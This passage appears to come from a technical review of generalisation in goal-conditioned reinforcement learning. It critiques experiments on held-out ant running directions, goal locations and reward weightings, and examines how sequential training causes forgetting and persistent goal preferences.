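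This can count as zero-shot because the definition used here allows a policy to adapt within the test episode. The rule has no reward term, and the coefficients are not retrained for the new direction. But to qualify, the score would have to include the first episode, starting from zero weights. Li and colleagues do not say whether the weights carry over from one episode to the next.

They also do not say how the ant learns which way to go. The rule contains no reward, so this information must come through the network's inputs, either as a command or as a reward signal. If it comes as a command, the ant has a goal-conditioned policy with an unusual kind of memory.

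Li and colleagues compared this network with spiking networks whose weights they trained directly and then kept fixed. They report that the network with changing weights generalised well to the 72 novel directions, while the fixed ones often settled into "suboptimal or trivial behaviors". For the ant, they give only curves, without the number of training runs or separate scores for trained and novel directions.

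The comparison may be weak evidence about generalisation. If a fixed network never learned to run well in the eight trained directions, its failure in the other 72 is to be expected. To separate poor learning from poor generalisation, the researchers would need a fixed network that performed as well as the changing one in the trained directions. Testing a network with fixed weights and an ordinary memory would also show whether changing the weights matters or whether any memory would work as well.

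A policy with a learned rule could also have memorised its training gaits. The rule has four coefficients per connection, so the search sets four times as many numbers as it would for fixed weights, which leaves plenty of room to store eight gaits. If the directions are evenly spaced, a policy that had only memorised those gaits would earn about 0.97 of the full reward on this split, so the published curves cannot show whether the policy did more than memorise.

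Park and Lee allow far more adaptation. During training, all tasks share the middle of the policy network (the backbone), but each task has its own linear layers, one before the backbone and one after. For the test direction, they freeze the backbone and start new linear layers and a new critic from scratch. The ant then trains in that direction with soft actor-critic, using the true reward. The procedure updates the layers after every step and has no fixed limit on practice, so it is ordinary reinforcement learning with part of the network frozen.

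The test direction is at the middle of the untrained half of the circle. In curves averaged over ten runs, the new layers learned the held-out tasks, while six older methods, including MAML, PEARL and VariBad, barely improved. PEARL and VariBad keep their weights fixed and infer the task from experience, so their failure is more relevant to zero-shot testing than the new method's success.

A control experiment suggests that the new method works mostly because of retraining. Park and Lee replaced the trained backbone with an untrained one with random weights. With new linear layers around it, this network performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning in most tasks, though slightly worse on ant directions. When episodes were longer than in training, the random backbone was again comparable to the trained one. An ant can therefore learn a new direction through the linear layers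 even if the backbone contains no knowledge of walking.

The trained backbone did help when the ant could not practise for itself. The network's outer layers were trained to copy a narrow set of near-expert demonstrations from the test task. On most tasks, the network then generalised better with the trained backbone than with the random one. This suggests that the trained backbone stores something useful, but the agent still needed demonstrations of the new task.

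One reason a trained backbone could help is that the ant is symmetric. A linear layer can swap the readings of opposite legs and another can swap their torques back, so a backbone that had learned to run at 90 degrees could also run at 270. But a random backbone also works, so the results do not show that the trained one is used in this way.

### Teaching every direction from one gait

Mavalankar used the symmetry of a flat floor to produce walking data in many directions. He first trained an ordinary policy to walk in one direction and kept the data from its training. For each recorded episode, he turned the robot's starting pose by a random angle and replayed the same torques in the simulator, so the robot walked the same path in a different direction. A new policy then learned to reproduce the recorded torques from the robot's state and a goal, which was the position the robot reached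 at the next step.

The full method adds an encoder that takes the state and the goal as input. Training penalises any difference between the encoder's outputs for an original step and its rotated copy. The policy acts on those outputs, so it should produce the same torques however the scene is rotated.

The test gave each robot a goal position and measured how close it came during the episode, so lower figures are better. The robots were a humanoid and two four-legged robots, an ant and a minitaur. The averages come from 100 runs with ten random seeds.

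| Training method | Ant | Humanoid | Minitaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with goals | 2.61 | 2.16 | 1.36 |
| Hindsight replay, better of two reward types | 2.48 | 2.89 | 1.38 |
| Recorded walking only | 2.16 | 2.78 | 1.40 |
| Recorded walking and rotated copies | 1.72 | 1.94 | 1.21 |
| Rotated copies and encoder | 1.11 | 1.78 | 0.90 |

Rotated copies reduced the ant's average distance by 20 per cent, and the encoder reduced the remaining distance by 36 per cent. For the humanoid, the corresponding reductions were 30 and 8 per cent. The distances varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.87 for the ant under the full method. If the 100 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.09, much smaller than the ant's improvement from either change.

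Even the best ant did not steer precisely. A policy trained on random movements came no closer than 3.17 to the goal on average. If that policy barely walked, the goals were roughly that far away. An ant that ran in a straight line 20 degrees off course would pass within 1.1 of such a goal, which is about the same as the full method's average. The measure also records only the ant's smallest distance from the goal in each episode, so an ant that reached the goal and ran past it would get full credit.

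The random rotations cover the whole circle, so this experiment has no held-out directions. It shows that recordings of one gait can supply the training data for every direction, but it does not test generalisation to a direction missing from the data. The copies also take as many simulator steps as the original recordings. On a flat, uniform floor, rotating the recorded numbers would avoid this extra simulation, though replaying the torques ensures that every copied step really happened in the simulator.

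### Which gains survive a large angular offset

In these studies, the agents tested farthest from their trained directions usually received the most help, so comparing the papers cannot show how performance falls as the angle increases.

| Study | Angular offset | Data from the test direction | Ant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to 22.5°, if evenly spaced | None beyond the test itself, as far as stated | Curves only |
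| Kim and colleagues | 45° | Two exploration episodes | Curves only |
| Jeong and colleagues | 54° to 90° | A specialist's recordings | Return of 139, next best 70 |
| Park and Lee | 90° or slightly more | Full retraining of the outer layers | Curves only |
| Mavalankar | No direction held out | Rotated walking in all directions | Closest distance of 1.11, against 2.16 without rotation |

Blending between neighbouring gaits could explain any success in the first study and in the version of the second with four trained directions. In both, each held-out direction probably has a trained direction on either side, and Kim and colleagues deliberately train the policy on mixtures. Their ant with two trained directions is a better test because a blend can reach only one of its three test directions. However, the published curve averages all three, so it doesn't show how well the ant did on the two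 that a blend can't reach.

Blending trained velocities cannot explain the higher ant score reported by Jeong and colleagues. The trained headings nearest the forward direction on either side are 189 degrees apart across the front, so no positively weighted mix of trained velocities points straight ahead. But the gain may not come from steering either. Running backwards 0.35 metres per second more slowly would add about 70 points over a 200-step episode, as much as the method's whole lead. Fewer falls or smaller torques could also raise the score. A plot of achieved headings would show whether the ant ever turned towards the front.

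Park and Lee show that an ant can learn a new direction 90 degrees or more from its training direction with enough practice, but their random backbone makes it hard to credit the earlier training. Rotated data clearly improved performance in every direction. Leaving a 60-degree wedge out of the random rotations and setting goals inside it would turn that experiment into a test of generalisation. An encoder that had learned to ignore rotation in general should work there too, while one that had learned only the angles in its data would probably do worse towards the middle of the wedge.

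## Experiments with goal locations and reward weightings

A goal can also be a place to reach or a mixture of rewards to collect, and researchers can hold these out of training just as they do directions. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) is an early example. Its agents mostly moved between squares in small grid worlds, where the researchers could calculate the best behaviour for every goal and hold out either scattered squares or a whole room.

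### One value function for many goals

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state. In these grids the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, and later rewards count for less, so the value is lower in states more steps from the goal. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value takes a short route. An ordinary value function V(s) covers a single goal, but a universal value function approximator V(s, g) can cover many because it takes the goal g as a second input.

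Schaul and colleagues built this function from two networks. One turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), and the other turns the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The value is the dot product of the two lists:

V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g)

Training has two stages. The researchers first put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each training goal. An algorithm then finds a short list of numbers for each row and column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list approximates the value in the table. In the second stage, two networks learn to produce these lists from descriptions of the states and goals. At test time, the goal network produces a list for an unfamiliar goal, and the dot product of that list with each state's list estimates the state's value for that goal. On one grid, two-stage training was about ten times faster than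 training both networks together from the start.

In their first test, they removed random entries from the table, and the agent's performance declined only gradually as they removed more. Each goal still appeared in the remaining entries, paired with other states, so no goal was held out. This is like training an ant to run at 60 degrees from some postures and testing it from others. They also encoded each goal as a separate on-off input, so a goal missing from the whole table would have had no trained weights.

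### Scattered squares and a whole room

Schaul and colleagues described each goal with a picture of the grid in which the agent stands on the desired square, so that they could hold out complete goals. They trained on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room grid with deadly lava squares, and tested on the other half. They scored policies on a scale where random movement gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100 per cent. They report that the policy reached a useful level on the held-out half, but show the scores only as curves.

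With half the squares used as training goals, most held-out goals are next to a trained one. A held-out goal with four open neighbours has at least one trained neighbour about 94 per cent of the time. An agent that had memorised its trained goals could walk to that neighbour and might then reach the held-out goal by chance, because the test policy chose its moves partly at random. A policy that walks to the nearest trained goal would therefore have been a useful comparison, like the nearest-direction policy for an ant.

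The researchers trained an agent on goals in three rooms of a four-room grid and tested it on goals in the fourth. Policy quality in the fourth room was 24% ± 8%, which is better than random movement but much closer to it than to the best possible behaviour. The score combines speed and reliability, so it does not show whether the agent usually arrived late or often failed to arrive.

Training included the fourth room's squares as states but never as goals. The two networks shared features so that what the agent learned about a square as a state could help when that square became a goal. An ant trained to run only in directions from the rear half of the circle doesn't have this help, because it may never have run forwards.

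Both tests gave the network correct values. A more realistic version used 12 separate learners, each estimating the values for one goal from a shared stream of experience. The researchers filled the table with these estimates, trained the two networks on it, and tested them on 25 unseen goals. The mean squared error was 0.6 on the trained goals and 0.4 on the unseen ones.

These errors are weak evidence about generalisation. The lower error on unseen goals suggests that those goals were easier to predict, and Schaul and colleagues mention that the data were unbalanced. The scale of the errors is also unclear. If the values lay between 0 and 1, as the grid rewards imply, a constant guess of 0.5 would have had an error of at most 0.25. The researchers do not report how often the agent reached the 25 goals.

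They also tried the method on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet. After training on 29 pellets, the network predicted values for five others. These predictions looked similar to the values from learners trained directly on those five. The 29 were a subset of 150 pellets spread over the screen, so this test was more like the one with scattered squares than the one with a missing room.

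In *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, Arora (2024) repeated the four-room test with an agent that chooses a skill and then uses it to choose actions. The higher-level value function has separate lists for the state, the goal and the skill, and the lower-level one adds a list for the action. The agent trained on 25 goals in three rooms. On three goals in the fourth room, it reached its target in close to the fewest possible steps.

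This looks much better than 24 per cent, but Arora measured steps to the goal and published the comparison as charts, so the two results have no common scale. The agent could also start in the fourth room during training. Arora's method beat a version that combined the state, skill and action into one list, but that version also did poorly on trained goals, so its failure in the fourth room may reflect poor learning rather than poor generalisation.

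### Mixing rewards

Borsa and colleagues defined each goal as a set of four weights. Their agent explored a simulated room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each weight set the reward for collecting one type of object. Under the weighting (1, −1, 0, 0), for example, the agent earned 1 for a television and lost 1 for a ball. They trained it on only four weightings, each with a 1 for one type of object and 0 for the rest. The held-out weightings included close variants such as (0, 0.9, 0, 0.1), mixtures of positive weights, mixtures of positive and negative weights, and weightings with no positive weight.

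We can compare the weightings by treating them as vectors and measuring the angles between them. The close variant is only 6 degrees from a trained weighting. The weightings (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) are both 45 degrees from the nearest trained one, but only the first can be made by adding positive multiples of trained weightings. The weighting (−1, −1, −1, −1) would be 120 degrees from all four trained weightings.

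The agent's network estimated successor features, which here are the discounted numbers of objects of each type that a policy would collect. The agent used them to choose its actions by generalised policy improvement, and Borsa and colleagues compared three sets of policies for it to evaluate:

| Policies evaluated | Source of generalisation | Result on held-out weightings |
|---|---|---|
| The network's guess at the policy for the new weighting | The network | Good, but the weakest of the three |
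| The four trained policies | Reuse of learned behaviour | Clearly better than the guess alone |
| All five | Both | Better than the guess alone, but sometimes worse than the four trained policies |

The five-policy version did worse than the four trained policies mainly on weightings with negative values. Borsa and colleagues suggest that errors in the guessed policy misled the agent, which is consistent with the trade-off in their theoretical bound. Two ordinary universal value functions, which did not use the linear form of the reward, did worse than all three. The published results are curves averaged over ten runs.

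Reusing trained policies works well here because the agent can choose again at every step. If televisions and balls are equally valuable, it can go to whichever is closer and collect more than a policy that seeks only one of them. But when an ant on an open floor is commanded to move at 45 degrees, its gaits for east and north are equally good at every step, so choosing between them gains nothing unless the ant deliberately alternates.

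The network's guess improved when training covered more weightings. For each update, the algorithm drew random weightings around the current one and used the same experience to learn what the policies for those weightings would collect. When it drew from a wider range, the guess almost matched the four trained policies. But some of the random weightings may have been close to the test weightings. The network learned about these random weightings even though the agent never had to act on them in training, much as hindsight relabelling can teach an ant about a held-out direction.

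The same problem affects the traveller example, in which the agent trained on coffee alone and food alone. The new method came close to the best possible reward on mixtures of the two, but its updates drew weightings from the whole square of values between 0 and 1, which contains every mixture in the test. The result shows that the agent can learn about many goals from experience with two, but the mixtures were not strictly held out.

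*The Option Keyboard* (2021) applies a similar idea to movement. Its agent had reward components for moving at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and combined them to move in other directions without further training of the underlying skills. Every other direction lies between two of these three and within 60 degrees of one, so the agent was interpolating. A policy that always moved in the nearest of the three directions would average 0.83 of the full reward over the circle and get 0.5 in its worst direction. The main task was to catch a moving target, and a second learner practised choosing the combinations for it, so success at that task is not zero-shot.

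### Unseen goals in stored data

An agent that learns only from recordings cannot test unfamiliar actions. Pessimistic value learning therefore lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings. Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected for the goal. Yang and colleagues argue that pessimism keeps a policy close to the goals in its data, while a network trained by weighted imitation can apply the pattern it has learned to new goals.

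The simplest experiment resembles a direction test. The policy moves a point on a plane towards a goal, choosing a small displacement at each step. The training goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals cover the full circle and a second one of radius 20. The table gives average success rates over five training runs for an existing weighted method (WGCSL), plain imitation, and a pessimistic method (CQL with hindsight relabelling).

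| Recordings | Test circle | Weighted imitation | Plain imitation | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 expert | Radius 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 10 expert | Radius 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 10 noisy | Radius 10 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 10 noisy | Radius 20 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 50 noisy | Radius 10 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 50 noisy | Radius 20 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

If the test goals on the smaller circle are evenly spread, an agent that reached every goal in the upper half and none in the lower would score 0.5. Weighted imitation scored 0.82, so it must have reached at least 64 per cent of the goals in the lower half. The pessimistic method scored 0.39, so it may have reached none of them, and Yang and colleagues observed that its paths stayed in the upper half. With 50 noisy recordings, however, the pessimistic method must have reached at least 68 per cent of the lower goals.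 Pessimism made generalisation harder with little data but did not prevent it. Plain imitation did worst on the noisy recordings because it copied bad actions along with good ones.

New goal directions are easier for the point than for an ant, since one rule, "step towards the goal", works for every goal on the plane. A network that has learned this rule from goals in the upper half can already move down. An ant has to coordinate its legs differently to run in a new direction, unless it turns first.

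Yang and colleagues' robot tasks are harder. In most of them, an arm reaches for a position or moves an object to one. In the last group, a robotic hand brings its fingers to target positions. The recordings cover only part of the space, such as the right side of a tabletop. The next table gives average success on the 9 tasks inside the recorded region and the 17 outside it. The last column is the outside average divided by the inside average.

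| Method | Inside region | Outside region | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' best version | 91.2% | 70.9% | 0.78 |
| Existing weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 0.70 |
| Pessimistic value learning | 68.7% | 46.5% | 0.68 |
| Imitation with relabelling but no weights | 62.3% | 28.8% | 0.46 |

The existing weighted imitation method beat the pessimistic one by 16 percentage points outside the region, but both kept about the same share of the success they had inside it. Much of the difference comes from how well each method learned inside the region. When sliding an object on the right side of the table, for instance, the pessimistic method succeeded 20 per cent of the time inside the region, compared with 71 per cent for weighted imitation.

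Without the sliding and hand tasks, weighted imitation's success rate falls from 97 per cent inside the region to 74 per cent outside it, and the pessimistic method's falls from 92 to 64. Weighted imitation still generalises better, but its advantage is smaller than in the overall averages. Adding the weights to relabelled imitation raised success outside the region from 28.8 to 53.1 per cent, but weighting alone does not guarantee good generalisation. GoFAR, which is also weighted, fell from 83 per cent inside the region to 41 per cent outside it.

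In four of the 17 tasks, the goal is inside the recorded region and only the object's starting position is outside it. Excluding these four tasks hardly changes the comparison, with the existing weighted method averaging 60 per cent and the pessimistic one 46 per cent.

### Directions in a learned space

The straight-line direction to a goal can be a poor guide for reaching it, because a wall may be in the way. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use an encoder to turn the current position and the goal into points in a learned 64-dimensional space, and give the policy the direction and distance from the first point to the second. The encoder learns from the agent's own paths, so distances in the space partly reflect the route around obstacles.

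The method had a higher final success rate than the same algorithm with ordinary goal coordinates on seven of nine navigation and manipulation tasks. On a task in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder, success rose from 4.4 to 55.4 per cent. Giving the policy with ordinary coordinates the same number of parameters as the new one raised its success only to 4.7 per cent, so network size does not explain the gain. On a task in which an ant moves a ball, the new method succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for ordinary coordinates.

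None of these results measures generalisation to held-out goals, because Swaminathan and colleagues report no goals kept out of training. Each task has its own goal region, and the agent trains for that task. Two of the cylinder tasks have goal regions that do not overlap, so a researcher could easily test generalisation by training the arm on one region and testing it on the other. Hindsight relabelling would have to exclude goals from the test region.

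Another of their experiments would be useful in any direction test. They took policies trained to steer a wheeled robot through a U-shaped maze and reversed only the direction input. Success fell from 45.8 to 0.2 per cent, which shows that the policies relied on the direction. The same check would identify an ant that ignored its command, because its behaviour would not change. It cannot replace a test on held-out directions, because an ant with eight memorised gaits would still respond strongly to the reversal.

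### A new maze is not a new goal

In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) tested agents on wall layouts they had not seen in training. The agents, a point and an ant, learned skills from recordings made in one maze and then had to reach goals in randomly generated mazes. Each skill earns reward for moving in one direction in a learned space. The method hides features that matter only for the maze's layout, so that a skill works the same way wherever the ant's body would respond similarly.

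In the first of two tests, the skills stayed fixed while a controller trained in each new maze for up to 800,000 steps to choose among them. Average success was 83 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the next best method. This shows that the skills transfer, but the complete agent was trained extensively in the test maze.

In the second test, the agent could not train in the new maze but received 50,000 states sampled from it, which it used to plan a route. On the ant tasks, the new method averaged 67.5 per cent and the next best averaged 26.5 per cent. Part of this lead may come from planning, because the new method planned in its learned space while most of the others used raw states. With the simple point agent, an older method that planned on raw states averaged 90 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the new method.

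Abbasfar and colleagues also set new tasks in the original maze, and the results show why goals and mazes need separate tests. A method called HIQL averaged 63 per cent on those tasks but only 3 per cent in new mazes, while the new method averaged 66 and 52 per cent. Another method, GCIQL, averaged 30 per cent in the original maze and 46 per cent in the new ones, so the two sets of tasks may not be equally difficult. The tasks in the original maze may also have involved familiar places, since the recordings could already have covered them.

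An ant can solve a new maze by running only in directions it has practised. Abbasfar and colleagues note that the four cardinal directions are enough for any layout of this kind. They assigned four learned skills to keyboard arrow keys, which a person used to steer the ant through an unfamiliar maze. An ant that had memorised four gaits could succeed in the same way.

### Filling in and reaching out

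The location of the held-out goals mainly determines whether an experiment tests interpolation between training goals or extrapolation beyond them. Some of these experiments hold out no goals.

| Experiment | Held out | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul and colleagues, one room | A random half of the squares as goals | Filling in |
| Schaul and colleagues, four rooms | All goals in one room | Reach |
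| Arora | All goals in one room | Reach |
| Borsa and colleagues | Mixtures of positive weights | Filling in |
| Borsa and colleagues | Weightings with negative values | Reach |
| Yang and colleagues, point | Most goals in the lower half-circle, and a larger circle | Reach |
| Yang and colleagues, robots | Goals or starting positions outside one region | Reach |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | No goals | Learning on trained goals |
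| Abbasfar and colleagues | Wall layouts | Reusing skills in new surroundings |

Schaul and colleagues' two tests suggest that generalising to goals in a whole region left out of training is much harder than generalising to scattered goals left out of training. But the tests used different grids and networks, so the missing room may not be the only cause of the drop to 24 per cent.

Holding out scattered headings when training an ant is like holding out scattered goal squares, and holding out a half-circle of headings is like holding out a whole room. The scores are not directly comparable, because an agent usually gets no reward for stopping one square short of its goal, while an ant that runs 45 degrees off course still gets 71% of the velocity reward. A direction score can therefore look high when the equivalent location score would be close to zero.

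A direct comparison would need only one kind of robot and 16 evenly spaced headings. One policy would train on every second heading and another on eight neighbouring headings, for the same number of steps, and each would be tested on the eight headings left out of its training. A baseline that always ran in the trained direction nearest the goal would score 0.92 on the first test set and 0.50 on the second, so the researcher would need to compare each policy with its own baseline. If the first policy beat its baseline and the second did not, the robot would have learned to run in directions between those it trained on, but not in directions outside their range.

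## Training on one direction at a time

Two policies can be trained on the same directions for the same number of steps and still score very differently on held-out directions because the training order differed. Suppose one ant gets a new direction at the start of every episode, while another follows a sequential schedule, running east for 500,000 steps, then north, then west, then south. By the end, the second ant may run south whatever the command. A researcher who saw only its held-out scores might conclude that the algorithm cannot generalise, even if the same algorithm would have learned to follow direction commands when trained on mixed episodes.

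Sequential training can fail in this way for two reasons. Practice in a later direction can overwrite the gait for an earlier one. The ant can also earn full reward without using the command, because the command never changes within a block.

### How later blocks overwrite earlier gaits

A network stores all its gaits in the same weights. While the ant trains to run north, every update changes those weights to improve how it runs north, and nothing in the update preserves its ability to run east. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

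In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) distinguish forgetting from interference, in which two tasks conflict even when an agent learns them together. They used three tasks in simulated 3D worlds and gave each task the same amount of experience under every schedule. The table shows scores averaged over all of training.

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
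|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, tasks mixed | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Tasks in turn, with half the data replayed | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

The network trained on all three tasks together did at least as well as the networks trained on one task each, so the tasks did not conflict. Training on the tasks one after another produced scores between 53 and 57 per cent of those from training on them together.

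Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024) report a similar loss in *Continual Diffuser (CoD)*. They trained a generative model on recordings of an ant running in four directions, one direction after another. Its average return over the four was 270. Replaying a small portion of the earlier recordings raised this to 478, and training on all four directions together gave 485. All three scores are on trained directions, so they don't measure generalisation to new ones.

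Retesting the trained directions at the end of training is therefore essential. The generalisation gap alone may not reveal forgetting, because an ant that always runs in one direction can have a gap of zero.

### Why a constant command need not be learned

A one-layer example shows how a network can earn full reward without using the command. Suppose the ant's velocity u has a constant part and a part that depends on the command:

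u = c + W g, where g = (cos θ, sin θ)

Here c comes from inputs that never change, and W is a two-by-two matrix of weights. The reward is u · g minus half the squared length of u, so the best response is u = g, which means running at speed 1 in the commanded direction. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input times the error, g − u.

The only solution that works for every command is for the constant part c to be zero and W to copy the command. During the east block, however, g is (1, 0) at every step, so the ant earns full reward whenever c and the first column of W add up to (1, 0). A network with c = (1, 0) and W = 0 ignores the command and still earns as much as the correct solution.

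The size of the inputs determines which of these solutions training finds. If the squares of the constant inputs add up to B, the constant part accounts for B/(B + 1) of each correction and the command's weights account for the rest. With nine constant inputs, each equal to 1, B is 9. Starting from zero, the network ends the east block with c = (0.9, 0) and a weight of 0.1 on the command. If the researcher then commands the ant to run west, it runs east at a speed of 0.8.

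The next table shows the ant's velocity in the commanded direction as the same network trains on blocks of east, north, west and south. Each block lasts until the ant responds perfectly to that block's command.

| Command | After four blocks in turn | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| North | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| West | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| South | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four held-out diagonals, average | 0.20 | 1.00 |

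After the four blocks, the ant runs within 30 degrees of south whichever of the four trained commands it is given. Its held-out average is 0.20, far below the 0.71 that the nearest-direction policy would score. Repeating the four blocks raises the held-out average only to 0.39. The same network steers perfectly on the diagonals when it trains on the same four directions mixed together.

The damage depends heavily on B. With a single constant input equal to 1, the held-out average after four blocks would be 0.88. An actual ant policy probably receives many inputs that are nearly constant, such as torso height, and a deep network adds hidden units that are active at nearly every step. Real networks are not linear, though, so the example shows only how the problem can arise.

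Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, observed the problem in a network with one hidden layer. The network classified images of a blob by horizontal position in one task and by vertical position in the other, and two on-off inputs indicated the current task. After training on the tasks in separate blocks, it applied the second task's rule to both, and none of its hidden units had become task-specific. Flesch and colleagues explain that neither task on its own required the network to use the task inputs. When the tasks were interleaved, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy and about 20 per cent of its hidden units became task-specific.

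*A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) also reports perfect accuracy with interleaved trials and forgetting with blocked ones. Both networks learned from correct answers supplied by the researchers, so poor exploration cannot explain the difference. In the experiment that Flesch and colleagues modelled, however, people were less accurate after interleaved training than after blocked training.

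A researcher can check for this problem by changing the command at the end of the first block, much as Swaminathan and colleagues reversed the direction input of their maze policies. If the ant keeps running the same way, it has not learned to use the command. Overwriting during later blocks cannot be the cause, because the ant has not trained on them yet.

### What the scheduling experiments found

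Repeated training can slow forgetting, but not reliably. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) alternated an agent between two small grid tasks, one with walls to cross and one in an empty room. They trained it with PPO, a common algorithm that learns from its latest experience and then discards it. The agent trained on the crossing task until it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, then in the empty room until its success at crossing fell to 10 per cent or less.

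The agent had to forget the crossing task before each switch back, so the informative result is how long forgetting took. In six of ten training runs, forgetting took longer with successive cycles. In the other four, the agent forgot and relearned at a fairly regular pace. It never lost the ability to relearn the task.

Practising one task sometimes partly preserved the agent's skill at a related one. Performance on two tasks that involved unlocking a door rose and fell together, whichever of the two the agent was practising. Practice at going to a door helped somewhat with going to an object, but practice with objects did not clearly help with doors. The same might hold for neighbouring ant directions, so a block of training at 45 degrees could preserve some skill at 60 degrees, while a block at 180 degrees could erase it.

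*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a direction test. A simulated car learned to park in spaces at four angles: perpendicular, 25 degrees diagonal, 50 degrees diagonal and parallel. Each angle had a training block of 500,000 steps. The researchers compared PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and Drama, which trains a PPO policy inside a learned model of the environment. They averaged results over five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

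PPO and Drama lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after training moved to the next angle. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer held the latest million steps, so perpendicular parking made up half of the stored data at step 1 million and a quarter at step 1.25 million, and would have been gone by step 1.5 million. Nolle and colleagues suggest that SAC was in effect still training on the old task while data from that task remained in the buffer.

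They then drew a parking task at random for each episode, keeping the total at 2 million steps. All three algorithms succeeded about as often as when trained on each task alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and the sequential schedule caused most of the loss.

The order of the blocks also mattered. When training began with parallel parking, the agents did worse on the other three angles than when trained on each one alone. Parallel parking was hard for every algorithm even on its own, partly because the reward treated a car facing the opposite way as badly parked. Nolle and colleagues suggest that trying to learn it first created a bias that hindered later learning. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where reinforcement learning in one domain limited what the model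 gained from the next.

The parking study also includes a small zero-shot test. Its forward transfer score measures how much higher the success rate is on each new angle, just before training on it begins, than the success rate of an untrained network. For PPO, the average was only 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The policy had just finished a block of training at a single angle, which may explain why generalisation looks so poor. The mixed runs held out no angle, so the study does not show whether mixing angles would have raised the score.

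In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of order by keeping the training data the same. They collected successful answers that language models had produced during reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the models on them, either in the original order or shuffled. They measured how far each copy had fallen from its best success rate on each problem. In six comparisons, the average fall was 4.7 to 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 2.8 to 7.2 when shuffled. Shuffling reduced the fall in every comparison, but the original order gave a higher final success rate in two.

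A policy trained on one goal at a time can still show zero-shot generalisation. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Transformer*, trained a simulated cheetah on six target speeds, from slowest to fastest, with 30,000 steps for each. Their network quickly forgot earlier speeds, but while training on the fourth speed it did better than a more conventional algorithm on several speeds it had not trained on. Its performance at one faster speed kept improving as the training speeds approached it. The schedule helped because each speed was only a small increase on the last. Training on east and then west would not help in this way.

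### Goals that persist from an earlier stage

An earlier goal can also survive later training and influence what an agent does in unfamiliar situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach one of 12 coloured shapes (three colours by four shapes). They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, one of the eight red or black shapes, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total.

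Each stage lasted 3 million PPO steps, and in these runs the maze contained only the current goal. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze, including some with a new colour or shape. The 24 possible objects made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

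The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating. These scores predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

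Agents trained on one goal and then another kept their first-stage preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the cross. This pattern held across the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared a colour or shape.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it and weakened learning about the new feature. An agent that had learned to reach a red diamond could reach a red cross by continuing to seek red, so it developed only a weak preference for crosses. Reversing the order of such goals could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong order effect when the goals shared no features.

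They explain these results with a model in which an object's value is v = φ · Sw. The list φ records the object's colour and shape, w holds ten numbers that training changes, and the matrix S describes how easily the agent learns about each feature. Training on a goal continues until its value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ:

new w = old w + ((1/τ − old v) / |Sᵀφ|²) · Sᵀφ

If the new goal shares a feature with the old one, the new goal's value is already high when the second stage begins. The difference 1/τ − old v is then small, so training changes little and the new feature gains little value. The one-layer ant follows a similar rule, because each block changes its weights only until the response to the current command is correct.

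Brown and Young tested the model on a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distractor object in the maze. The table gives the average prediction error.

| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Ignores everything before the last stage | 0.204 |
| Guesses all outcomes equally | 0.368 |

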